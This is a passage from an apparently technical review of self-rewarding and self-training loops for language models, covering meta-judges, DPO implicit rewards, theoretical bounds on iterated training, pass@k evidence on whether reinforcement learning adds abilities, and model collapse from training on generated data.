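| Round | Win rate with meta-judge | Win rate without | Agreement with people, with meta-judge | Agreement with people, without |
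|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.47% | 25.47% | 63.20% | 63.20% |
| 1 | 27.85% | 26.93% | 57.73% | 63.04% |
| 2 | 32.66% | 30.38% | 66.64% | 64.14% |
| 3 | 35.45% | 34.87% | 63.35% | 60.23% |
| 4 | 39.44% | 35.49% | 62.96% | 61.48% |

The win rates rose in all four rounds, while the answers grew only slightly, from 1,943 to 2,003 characters. That is a stronger result than Yuan and colleagues' raw win rates. The gain on Arena-Hard was smaller, from 24.2% to 29.1% with the meta-judge and to 27.3% without it. Each score has a margin of error of about two points.

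Agreement with people peaked after the second round and then fell back to about where it had started, while the win rate rose by almost seven more points. The human-ranked test has only 190 prompts, so the peak may be partly noise, but agreement did not climb steadily as the view predicts. The researchers suggest that the model's answers had drifted away from the human-written answers in the test.

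Their other tests used answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and took GPT-4's judgments as the standard. In one, each judge picked the best and worst of seven answers. GPT-4 agreed with 61.7% of these choices at the start and 64.5% after four rounds. The loop without a meta-judge reached 64.4%. On 170 pairs that GPT-4 had already ranked, the version with the meta-judge agreed with GPT-4 on 57.4% and the version without it on 53.0%, a difference only slightly larger than the standard error.

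The meta-judge also developed biases. When two gradings gave different scores, the starting model chose the higher one 63% of the time, which rose to 98% after one round of training. Training on these choices pushed the judge's average score from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5, leaving less room to tell answers apart. When two gradings gave the same score, the rate at which the meta-judge chose the first one rose from 48% to 88%. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, so the meta-judge's largest advantage in win rate, about four points, came in a round without judge training. The meta-judge had the same problem as the judge, because nothing outside the model checked it.

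A comparison with SPPO also counts against this view. Starting from the same Llama model, SPPO reached a 38.77% win rate in three rounds with a fixed judge, PairRM. The 0.7-point difference from the self-judged model is well within the test's error. Another fixed judge did worse. When the researchers replaced the self-judge with Starling-RM-34B, an outside reward model, the first round ended at 24.63% instead of 27.85%, perhaps because Starling favours long answers. So a self-judge can match a good fixed judge, but at these win rates there is no sign of a limit that only a self-judge can overcome.

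### Why the learning signal fades

Even an accurate judge needs answers that differ. In a self-rewarding loop both the winner and the loser come from the current policy, and as the policy improves its worst answers improve too. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trace the effect through the gradient of the DPO loss, which gives the direction and size of each training update:

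$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\Big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the quantity inside the logistic function in the DPO loss. It is zero at the start of every round, so the first bracket is one half for every pair. The second bracket is the change that would make the winner more likely minus the change that would make the loser more likely. For two paraphrases these changes are nearly the same, so their difference is close to zero. Wang and colleagues prove that the size of this difference is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers.

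The proof treats each text as a point in a continuous space, and the constant can vary between pairs, so it explains a tendency more than it predicts a collapse. The tendency does appear in practice. Over four rounds of self-rewarding with Llama-3.1-8B, the quality gap between winners and losers, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, shrank by a factor of nine. The length-controlled win rate still rose from 17.54% to 19.92% in the last round, but the Arena-Hard score fell from 9.4 to 8.8. Close pairs cause a second problem, because the judge's choice between two answers that are about equally good is mostly chance.

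The remedy also considers an older model's answers as losers and a further-trained model's answers as winners. The current policy and the original fine-tuned model each write seven answers to each prompt, and the current policy grades all fourteen. The current policy's best answer becomes the winner, and the worst of the fourteen becomes the loser. A first DPO run on these pairs produces a temporary model, which writes seven more answers. If the current policy grades one of these above its own best, that answer replaces the winner. The developer then discards the temporary model and trains the current policy on the updated pairs.

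Each of these rounds needs two training runs, so Wang and colleagues compared two rounds of their method with four of plain self-rewarding. With GPT-4o as the test judge, their method had a length-controlled win rate of 27.94%, against 19.92% for plain self-rewarding. Most of the gain came from using old losing answers, since four rounds with that change alone reached 25.73%. The benefit was 12.5 points on Qwen2.5-7B, about three on Llama-3.1-70B, and almost nothing on a 3-billion-parameter Llama.

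The method keeps the updates large, but it may change what the policy learns from them. A rejected answer from the original model may contain an error that the policy has already stopped making, and learning to avoid old errors is different from learning to choose between two good answers. The higher test scores suggest that the method is still worth using for two rounds, but after ten, the policy might have little left to learn from the original model's answers.

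Wang and colleagues also replaced the self-judge, which changed every round, with two versions of AutoJ, a fixed outside judge. The 6-billion-parameter version gave about the same results as self-judging with the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The 13-billion version, which was a better judge to begin with, gave clearly better results. The self-judge also had outside help, because its grading examples came from GPT-4o.

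### Rewards without written verdicts

Written grades are coarse, and small models give them unreliably. DPO offers another source of rewards, the implicit reward that a trained policy already contains. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, built a loop called DICE on this idea. They began with models that had already gone through DPO on UltraFeedback. In round $t$ the reward is

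$$r_t(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y\mid x)}$$

so an answer scores well if the previous round of training made it more likely. The judge writes nothing. It only has to compute the answer's probability under two versions of the model.

Putting this reward into the optimum of the KL-penalized objective shows what an ideal version of the loop would do:

$$\pi_t(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y\mid x)}$$

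If the last round doubled the odds of one answer against another, the next round doubles them again. The reward also stays the same from round to round, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. In the ideal case, DICE therefore behaves like a loop with a fixed judge, whose preferences are those the model learned from UltraFeedback. A real loop can do better or worse, because the model extends those preferences to new answers and never reaches the exact optimum.

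Both models improved over two rounds. Llama-3-8B-DPO's length-controlled win rate rose from 18.20% to 25.08% after the first round and 27.55% after the second, and Zephyr-7B's rose from 12.69% to 19.03% and then 20.71%. When the same models graded their answers in writing, they ended at 21.80% and 14.14%. Chen and colleagues chose $\beta$ by AlpacaEval 2.0 score, which probably inflates all of these figures, though they did so for every method.

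DICE needed two additions. The first subtracts a length penalty from the reward, set so that winning and losing answers have the same average length. Without it, winning answers were 1,031 characters longer on average. The second replaces half of the new pairs with pairs from the original preference data, so that the model doesn't forget that data. On Zephyr, one round with neither addition reached only 13.32%, barely above the starting point. The length penalty alone raised this to 18.88%, the original data alone to 15.92%, and both together to 19.03%. Most of the first round's gain therefore came from correcting a length bias that the self-judge could not remove.

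On 500 pairs of the model's own answers, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same preference data and 65.6% for an outside one trained on 555,000 comparisons. A model may well be a good judge of text like its own. But Chen and colleagues saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds, and they warn that a poor initial reward can make the loop collapse.

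In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) found that self-rewarding can make models of seven to eight billion parameters worse. They too used an implicit reward, because written grading lowered performance from the first round. They tested the models on four sets of multiple-choice questions and GSM8K, and drew some of the training prompts from the same collections. Llama-2 averaged 49.35% after supervised fine-tuning, then fell to 48.00% after one round of plain self-rewarding and 40.08% after two. Llama-3 hardly changed, going from 80.24% to 80.71% over the two rounds.

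They blame labels that are too confident. DPO treats one answer as the winner even if the two are equally good, and the next round's judge inherits whatever the policy learned from that accident. CREAM measures how far the judge deserves trust by having the current model and the previous round's model rank the same five answers. If the models agree on eight of the ten possible pairs, the consistency $C$ for that prompt is 0.8. The average over all prompts then sets the weights in the loss:

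$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CREAM}}=C\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w,y_l)+(1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_l,y_w)$$

The second term trains on the same pair with the labels swapped. For a single pair, the plain DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the implicit rewards of the winner and loser widens. The combined loss is lowest when that gap is $\log\big(C/(1-C)\big)$, which is about 1.4 for $C=0.8$ and zero for $C=0.5$. The policy therefore learns no preference between the two answers when the judge agrees with its predecessor only as often as chance.

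With this change, Llama-2 ended at 50.51% and Llama-3 at 83.37%. In the plain loop, Llama-3 after one round agreed with its predecessor on only 39% of pairs, which is worse than chance. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because two versions of a model can make the same mistake. Rewards based on a majority vote among a model's answers have the same problem. An outside reward model, helped by the benchmarks' known answers, brought Llama-2 to 59.35%. CREAM kept Llama-2, the weaker model, from getting worse but closed little of the gap to that score.

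### What the theory guarantees

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* offers a general explanation of why repeated self-rewarding succeeds. Its theorems cover only loops that use an answer's log-probability as the reward. The central quantity, the policy condition number, measures how unsure the policy is of its own favourite answer:

$$\kappa_t=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t\big(y_t^*(x)\mid x\big)}\right]$$

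Here $y_t^*(x)$ is the most probable response to prompt $x$ in round $t$. If that response has a probability of 1% on every prompt, $\kappa_t$ is 100.

The first theorem limits what one round can do. It counts a prompt as a failure if the trained policy gives its favourite answer a probability of at most one half. For any training algorithm there is some hard case in which

$$\Pr_x\big[\text{failure after one round}\big]\;\gtrsim\;\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

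where $n$ is the number of training examples, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate models, and the symbol $\gtrsim$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. An unsure starting model with too little data will fail on a constant share of prompts. The threshold of one half matters because chat models often write by choosing the likeliest token at each step. Suppose 60% of the probability goes to answers that begin with "Use", split evenly between two of them, and 40% goes to one answer that begins with "Soak". The last answer is the most probable, but step-by-step choice begins with "Use" and misses it.

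The second theorem covers $T$ rounds. With high probability over the sampled data,

$$\Pr_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^*(x)\mid x)\le 1-\delta\big]\;\lesssim\;\frac{B_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt n},\qquad B_T=c^{-1/2}+\kappa_0^{1/2}\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{-(T-1)/2}$$

The left side is the share of prompts on which the final policy does not yet put nearly all its probability on its most likely answer. The second term of $B_T$, which reflects the effect of the starting model, shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. According to the paper, this is why iteration works, with early rounds stabilizing the policy and later ones depending only on the amount of data.

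The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The class of models must contain the exact optimum, and the KL penalty must be weak, with $\beta$ no larger than about $1/\sqrt n$. The constant $c$ is the lowest probability, across all rounds and prompts, that the policy assigns to its most likely answer, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between that answer and the second most likely one. Both must stay above zero in every round, so the theorem assumes part of the stability it is meant to explain.

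The definition of $c$ also weakens the claim about iteration. Because $c$ is a minimum that includes the starting model, $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$. So $B_T$ is at most $2/\sqrt c$ after one round and never less than $1/\sqrt c$, which means that rounds after the first improve the stated bound by at most a factor of two. The starting model's influence also doesn't vanish, because a poor starting model makes $c$ small and the bound depends on $c$ after any number of rounds.

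For chat, the bound requires an impractical number of examples. If an answer is 400 tokens long and the policy never gives a token more than a 90% chance, the most probable answer has a probability below $10^{-18}$. With $\gamma$ around one, the bound would need roughly $10^{18}$ examples per round to rule anything out. A good chat model also shouldn't pass this test, because there are thousands of good ways to phrase a letter and the test counts a policy that spreads its probability over them as a failure.

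The larger difficulty is that the theorems don't measure the quality of answers. Suppose that on the question about the wool jumper the policy recommends the hot wash 60% of the time and cold water 40%. With log-probability as the reward and $\beta=0.5$, an exact round cubes these probabilities and rescales them. The hot wash rises to 77%, and after a second round to 97%. This is success by the theorem's measure, even though hot water shrinks wool. The result guarantees quality only if the model's most likely answer is usually a good one, in which case the loop sharpens what the model already knows. The paper cites evidence that log-probability rewards work well on reasoning tasks, where that condition may often hold. But in this theory the judge only becomes more certain, not more accurate as Yuan and colleagues had hoped.

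## The case that such training only brings out what the model already knows

Some researchers think that all of these loops, regardless of the judge, mainly make a model more likely to give good answers it could already give. On this view, sampling produces a few answers that are better than the model's usual ones, the judge picks them out, and training makes them common. Progress stops when sampling no longer produces much that is better for the judge to pick. Win rates can rise before then, as they did with SPPO, but the starting model limits how far. Most of the direct evidence comes from mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers, and it is less clear how much of it applies to chat.

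### Repeating the update

If the reward $r$ stays fixed and each new policy becomes the next reference, $T$ ideal rounds of the KL-penalized update amount to one larger step:

$$\pi_T(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(T\,\eta\,r(x,y)\big)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\eta$ is the step size, equal to $1/\beta$. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, scored 0 (poor), 1 (decent) and 2 (excellent). With a step size of 1, their probabilities change as follows.

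| Round | Poor | Decent | Excellent | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 1.83 |
| 10 | below 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 2.00 |

The decent answer becomes more common at first, and then the excellent one replaces it, so later rounds help here. But the average score can never pass 2, and an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero.

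A real loop has to find the excellent answer by sampling, and five samples include it only about 5% of the time. In the other 95% of cases, the judge can't pick it, so the model can at most learn to prefer the decent answer to the poor one. SPPO used each prompt only once, so it never sampled again for prompts where it had missed the best answer.

Real training also departs from the formula in ways that can help, because the formula treats every prompt separately, while a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. Suppose each of 20,000 prompts has a 1% chance of getting an excellent answer each time the model is sampled. With five samples per prompt, about 980 prompts would get at least one. If those answers all checked what a garment was made of before recommending a treatment, training on them could spread the habit to the other 19,000 or so prompts. So the limit for a single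 prompt isn't a strict limit for the whole model, although bad habits can spread too.

The reward in SPPO also changes every round, because it is the win rate against the current policy. In the example, the excellent answer starts with a win rate of 99.5% and the decent one with 84.5% if the judge always prefers the better answer, since both beat the common poor answer. With the same step size, the first round multiplies the odds of excellent against decent by only 1.16, compared with 2.7 under the fixed scores. The excellent answer's advantage grows as poor answers disappear, and it still becomes the most common answer in the end.

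### Sharpening and coverage

Training a model on its own output sometimes improves its test scores, even though the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that such training can't create new information. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, argue that the knowledge was already in the model but took a lot of computation to reach. Finding a model's single most probable response can be intractable, because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length, but computing the probability of a response that is already written is easy. Training can do the search in advance, so that the model gives the result directly when asked.

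They call this sharpening, which they define as any process that shifts a policy towards responses with a higher self-reward. The self-reward is a score derived from the model itself, such as a written grade or a vote among its answers. Their theorems use the response's log-probability under the starting model, while the later paper *Why Self-Rewarding Works* uses its log-probability under a policy that changes every round. The difficulty of sharpening depends on the coverage coefficient $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$, which the later paper calls the policy condition number $\kappa_0$. It is the average of $1/p$ over prompts, where $p$ is the probability of the starting model's most likely response. A few bad prompts can dominate this average. If $p$ is 50% on nine prompts out of ten and 0.1% on the tenth, the coefficient is about 102, of which the tenth prompt contributes 100.

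Huang and colleagues prove that an algorithm that only samples responses and reads off their probabilities can't avoid this cost. In the worst case, to make the favourite response more likely than not on all but a share $\epsilon$ of prompts, it needs at least

$$m\;\gtrsim\;\frac{C\,\log|\Pi|}{\epsilon^{2}\,\big(1+\log(C/\epsilon)\big)}$$

samples in total, where $C$ is a bound on the coverage coefficient and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate models. A simple method comes close to this limit. It draws on the order of $C_{\mathrm{cov}}/\epsilon$ responses to each prompt, keeps the most probable one and fine-tunes the model on it. With a coefficient of 100 and a tolerated failure rate of 10%, that means roughly a thousand responses per prompt. SPPO drew five. Chat doesn't need one exact favourite response, and Huang and colleagues also prove versions that accept any response nearly as probable,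 which require much less coverage.

Their theory also contains an exception to this view. An algorithm that gets a bonus for exploring unusual responses can sometimes work without coverage. The amount of sampling it needs then depends on how much it can learn from one response about others, which is a formal counterpart to sharing parameters across prompts. For one simple class of models, it needs exponentially less sampling. Nobody has shown that large chat models have the required structure, and SPPO and the self-rewarding loops sample without an exploration bonus.

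Huang and colleagues tested whether a model's more probable responses are also more accurate. They drew 50 responses to each question and kept the most probable one. Most of the tasks were mathematics, logic and science questions. The kept response was more accurate than a single random sample for every combination of model and task. Compared with choosing the most probable token at each step, this method improved accuracy for some combinations and reduced it for others. One cause of the losses was that short answers are more probable because they contain fewer tokens, so the selection could favour answers that skipped the reasoning.

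Fine-tuning Phi-3.5-Mini on the selected responses raised its accuracy by 19% in relative terms on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems, and by 2% on GSM8K, compared with step-by-step choice in the original model. Mistral-7B improved by 9% on MATH, with an error of more than five points. These combinations of model and problem set had looked promising beforehand, and the results come from the best checkpoints, so they show that sharpening can work but not how often it does.

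### The gap between writing and judging

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model stands to gain from its own judgment before any training takes place. Their generation-verification gap compares the answers a model writes with those that remain after a judge has filtered or reweighted them:

$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g)=J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big)-J(f)$$

The model $f$ writes the answers and the model $g$ judges them. In self-improvement, they are the same model. $J$ is average quality, which in these experiments means accuracy. $\hat u_g$ is the judge's score, and $w$ turns that score into a weight. Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a problem and 60 are right. As judge, it accepts 50 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. About 71.4% of the accepted answers are right, compared with 60% of all the answers, so the gap is 11.4 points. The relative gap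 divides this by 40 points, the most that accuracy could have risen, which gives about 29%.

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from base models in several families, which had been pretrained but not trained to chat. On GSM8K and MATH, the smallest models had no positive gap under nearly all the judging methods, even though they got some questions right. When the model reasoned before giving a score, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used in pretraining, and Song and colleagues suggest that it rises linearly with the logarithm of that amount. The absolute gap showed no such trend, partly because stronger models make fewer mistakes to correct.

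The gap almost disappears when judging an answer takes the same knowledge as writing it. For example, a model that doesn't know a date can't recognize the correct one. On trivia questions, Qwen2-72B was right 41% of the time, and filtering its own answers changed its accuracy by less than one point. Checking a completed four-by-four Sudoku grid is much easier than solving one, yet only the largest models had a substantial gap on this task. Filtering raised Qwen2-72B's accuracy from 9% to 26%, but the smaller Qwen2 models gained nothing, so a task that is easy to check in theory may still be too hard for a particular model to check.

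The gap also shrank when Song and colleagues repeated the process on GSM8K, falling close to zero after two or three rounds for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The example above suggests why. If training reproduces the accepted answers exactly, the new model is right 71% of the time, and all its remaining errors are ones that the judge accepts. A perfectly consistent judge would then accept everything the new model wrote, so the gap would be zero after one round. In practice, judges are less consistent and training is less exact, so the process takes more rounds.

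In the first round, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models gained more accuracy than their gap could explain, because some of the improvement came from learning to write the final answer in the format the test required, not from judging. Anyone who measured only accuracy before and after training would have mistaken this for better mathematics.

An outside judge can partly avoid this limit. When Song and colleagues paired different models, the gap grew with a larger judge and shrank with a larger answering model, whose errors were harder to spot. When a small model judged a large one, the gap was not reliably positive. PairRM is also small, but it had learned from human preferences, whereas the judges in that study had not been trained to judge.

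Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a longer run, reported in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*. They ran a mathematics loop called R-Zero for 15 rounds with a 4-billion-parameter model that also wrote its own questions. After each round, they trained a small language model on that round's text and measured how much worse it predicted the next round's text. This measure of new content reached zero in round 3, and accuracy peaked in round 4. The measure can't distinguish useful new content from unfamiliar mistakes, but the timing fits the idea that the model had nothing left to learn from the loop.

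Chat loops haven't levelled off as clearly. SPPO's Llama model and the model trained with a meta-judge were both still gaining about four points in their last rounds. These results can't show whether gains in chat take longer to run out or whether the win rates also reflected changes in style.

### Can the untrained model already solve the problem?

A more direct test of this view is to give the original model many attempts at each problem. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program marks the model's solutions right or wrong and training makes the right ones more likely. The paper compared pass@k, the chance of success within $k$ attempts, before and after training.

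Suppose a model solves problem A 1% of the time and problem B 30% of the time, and training changes these rates to 0% and 90%. Average accuracy with one attempt (pass@1) rises from 15.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the original model solves problem A 92% of the time and problem B almost always, for an average of 96%, while the trained model averages only 50% because it never solves problem A. Pass@1 can therefore rise even when the model can no longer solve some problems it used to solve occasionally.

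Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal in mathematics, code and image-based problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and passed them as $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the original version of a 32-billion-parameter model was about nine points ahead at $k=128$. On AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, the original model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could solve. In a separate run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell as training went on.

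Lucky guesses explain little of this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the 25 hardest grade-school problems that each model had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of the original model's problems and 23 of the trained model's. Lucky guesses are even less likely in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests. Their claim that all the trained model's reasoning was already in the original is harder to establish. One piece of evidence is that the original model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they checked this on only two problems.

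Training on solutions from a stronger model, by contrast, raised pass@k well above the original model's at every number of attempts tested. This supports the distinction between training on a model's own responses and training on external ones, because a stronger model can provide solutions that the original model would practically never have sampled.

Despite this result, the trained model's single answer is more useful to anyone who can't tell which of the original model's 256 attempts is correct. The test also can't clearly separate problems the original model rarely solves from problems it can't solve at all. If the model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, 256 attempts will almost always miss the solution, and training that made the model solve it routinely would appear to have created a new ability.

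The methods that Yue and colleagues tested may also have been poor at exploring. Increasing the samples per problem from 8 to 32 slightly improved the trained model at large $k$, but the original model still overtook it. Yue and colleagues left open whether training on a much larger scale could change that. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes the broader conclusion and claims that training on problems in a planned order, called a curriculum, can take a model beyond its original abilities.

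Other researchers have replied by questioning what pass@k can detect. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They broke each solution into steps and tracked which arrangements of steps the models had learned. After training, the models could handle more numbers than they had trained on and arrangements that hadn't appeared in training, though some lopsided arrangements remained difficult. A single pass@k figure would show none of this. But generalizing in this way doesn't prove that the original model could never have produced those solutions.

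The same test would be hard to apply to chat, because no program can decide whether any of 256 condolence letters is good. A judge could pick the best letter, but the result would then depend on the judge's taste as well as the model's ability.

### Learning from unfiltered answers

If a loop only brings out existing ability, the judge may matter less than it seems. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used no judge. They had each model write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, removed only empty and one-line responses, and trained the model on the rest without checking whether any were correct.

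On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems, Qwen3-30B-Instruct improved from 42.4% to 55.3% with one attempt and from 53.5% to 71.6% with five. All six models tested improved with one attempt, by 2 to 13 points. The larger gain with five attempts suggests that the model's solutions hadn't become nearly identical, but five attempts are too few to compare with the tens or hundreds at which Yue and colleagues saw the original models outperform the trained ones.

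Training a model on its own ordinary samples shouldn't change it on average, because those samples follow the distribution the model already has. The researchers instead raised the temperature, which evens out the probabilities of possible tokens, and discarded the least likely tokens at each step. Fine-tuning then built the effects of this modified sampling into the model.

Zhang and colleagues explain the gain by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At some, only one token is right and any other breaks the code. At others, several tokens can begin different valid solutions. Their training removed unlikely tokens at the first kind of position while keeping several good options at the second. Small changes like these add up. If a program has 100 places where a wrong token would break it, and the model has a 1% chance of error at each, it gets all 100 right 37% of the time. Cutting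 that chance to 0.2% raises the figure to 82%, although the model has learned no new algorithm.

Changing only the original model's sampling settings had a much smaller effect. Accuracy stayed between 41.3% and 43.5% across the temperatures tested, because one setting has to work for both kinds of position.

In one test, the researchers raised the temperature to 2 and stopped discarding unlikely tokens when sampling the training responses. About 62% of the responses contained no usable code, and many turned into gibberish partway through. Training on them still raised accuracy to 48.1%, so the gain can't have come mainly from the solutions being correct. However, the gain did depend on discarding unlikely tokens when the trained model wrote its test answers.

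A model can improve after training on its own answers even if nobody ranks them, so when a loop includes a judge, a higher score doesn't by itself show that the model learned from the judge. To measure the judge's contribution, a developer could train the same model on pairs with randomly assigned winners and losers. Comparing SPPO with DPO and IPO doesn't measure that contribution, because all three used PairRM's rankings.

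The method doesn't always work. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) found that training a model on its own unfiltered answers can make it worse, and that having the model check the answers first improved results in several domains. Zhang and colleagues also trained each model only once, so their results don't show that the gain would continue over repeated rounds. A letter may also have far fewer places where one wrong token ruins everything than a program does.

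### Making rare answers routine

Even if a loop adds nothing new, it is useful to make a rare good answer routine. In the earlier example, five ideal rounds raise the chance of the excellent answer from 1% to 83%. Getting the same chance from the original model would take nearly 180 samples and a judge that could recognize the excellent one. Someone who asks how to clean a jumper usually reads one answer, so it matters little to them whether the model could have given it before.

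Training on easier prompts can also help a model find answers to harder ones that use the same skills. Suppose a task needs four skills, and the model applies each correctly 10% of the time, independently of the others. It gets all four right once in 10,000 attempts, so five samples will almost certainly miss the complete solution. If easier prompts first raise each skill to 90%, the model gets all four right 66% of the time, and five samples will almost always include a success that a later round can reward. The complete solution always had some probability under the original model, but a loop that started with the hardest task would probably never have found it.

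The evidence that models combine skills this way is mixed. *OMEGA* (2025) tested reinforcement learning on families of mathematics problems. On problems about rotating polygons, accuracy started at 13% and rose by almost 70 percentage points, which shows that training can make rare successes common. When training covered two skills separately, the model's ability to combine them improved much less. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most cases.

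*Select and Improve* (2026) isolated the role of the starting model using chains of algebra problems, in which each answer fed into the next problem. If the model had seen worked examples of two-part chains before reinforcement learning, the training greatly improved its performance on chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, the model didn't improve at all, even though it could solve the separate parts. The paper notes that this conflicts with earlier work by Lifan Yuan, Weize Chen and others, in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it already had. The difference may depend on whether the starting model ever links the steps by chance, since training can't reward a combination that never appears.

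Combining existing problems into new prompts can help. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% for the same model trained on the original problems. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 78.4% and 58.5%, respectively. These results compare only trained models, so they don't show whether the original model could have solved the chains with enough attempts. But training on pairs made the models much better at chains of three, even though the joined problems contained no new mathematics or worked solutions.

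## The case that training on own output degrades a model without outside information

If a loop only brings out what a model already knows, its gains should eventually run out. On the most pessimistic of the four views, a model that keeps training on its own output will then get worse. Any sample of a model's writing leaves out some of what the model could have written, so the next model trains on incomplete data and its own output leaves out a little more, with nothing inside the loop to restore what was lost. When researchers report lasting gains from a loop, people who hold this view expect to find that human judgments or automatic checks supplied new information.

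Most of the evidence is about models trained to imitate everything the previous model wrote. It applies only partly to preference loops, because they train on comparisons between samples.

### Refitting a distribution to its own samples

The simplest example has no neural network. Take a Gaussian, the familiar bell curve, with variance $\sigma_0^2$. Draw $n$ numbers from it and fit a new Gaussian to them by maximum likelihood, which means picking the mean and variance that make those numbers most probable. Then throw the numbers away and draw the next $n$ from the fitted curve. The fitted mean lies in the middle of the sample, so the numbers are closer to it, on average, than to the true mean, and the fitted variance comes out slightly too small. For a single fit the expected variance shrinks by a factor of $(n-1)/n$, a familiar bias that Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable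 Even as Real Data Vanishes*, also recover. Over $k$ generations the factors multiply:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma_k^2\big]=\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)^{k}\sigma_0^2$$

With $n=100$, about 37% of the variance remains after 100 generations.

Most runs end up lower than this, because a few runs in which the variance happened to grow pull the average up. The typical run keeps only about 13% of its original variance. Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ removes the bias and keeps the expected variance at its original value. But *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the variance still goes to zero, because random gains and losses multiply. A variance that falls by half and then rises by half ends at three quarters of where it began. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore warns against relying on averages over many runs, which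 can look healthy when most individual runs have degenerated.

According to Suresh and colleagues, collapse takes roughly $n$ generations when each generation draws $n$ samples, so large samples slow it down. They also calculated how quickly a model that is only a table of word frequencies loses words. A word that occurred $\lambda$ times in the original text has a probability of at least $1-e^{-\lambda/k}$ of surviving $k$ generations. A word that occurred 500 times will almost certainly last 50 generations. If it occurred only five times in a large text, their bounds put its chance of lasting that long between about 10% and 26%.

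In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this loss of rare content early model collapse. In late collapse, the model settles on a narrow distribution that bears little resemblance to the original. Sampling alone causes both in these examples. Neural networks add further errors, because they can't represent the data exactly and training doesn't find the best fit they could achieve. The slow rates for bell curves and word counts may therefore underestimate how fast language models degrade.

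### Language models trained on their predecessors' text

Shumailov and colleagues ran the experiment on OPT-125m, Meta's 125-million-parameter language model. They measured perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts a text. On a set of Wikipedia articles, OPT-125m's perplexity was 115 before fine-tuning and averaged 34 afterwards. A perplexity of 34 is equivalent to choosing each token from 34 equally likely options.

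They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the fine-tuned model continue each block for another 64, which produced an artificial dataset the same size as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, had it generate its own continuations, and repeated the process for several generations. They ran each version of the experiment five times.

In one version, Shumailov and colleagues used no original text after the first generation. They describe the loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean a rise from 20 to 28 or a rise of 20 to 28 points. Either way, the later models still predicted the articles much better than OPT-125m had before fine-tuning. In the other version, they included a random 10% of the original data in every generation and saw only minor degradation.

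The damage is easier to see in the generated text. When given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model continued with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. As rare content disappeared, later models produced more text to which the original model assigned high probability. They also accumulated new errors, producing more text that the original model would practically never have generated.

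The researchers generated each artificial dataset with beam search, which made this outcome more likely. Beam search looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling from everything the model might write, so each dataset lacked unusual phrasing before the next model trained on it. They also checked whether repeated phrases explained the result, but penalizing repetition roughly doubled the perplexity.

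### Adding synthetic data to the original

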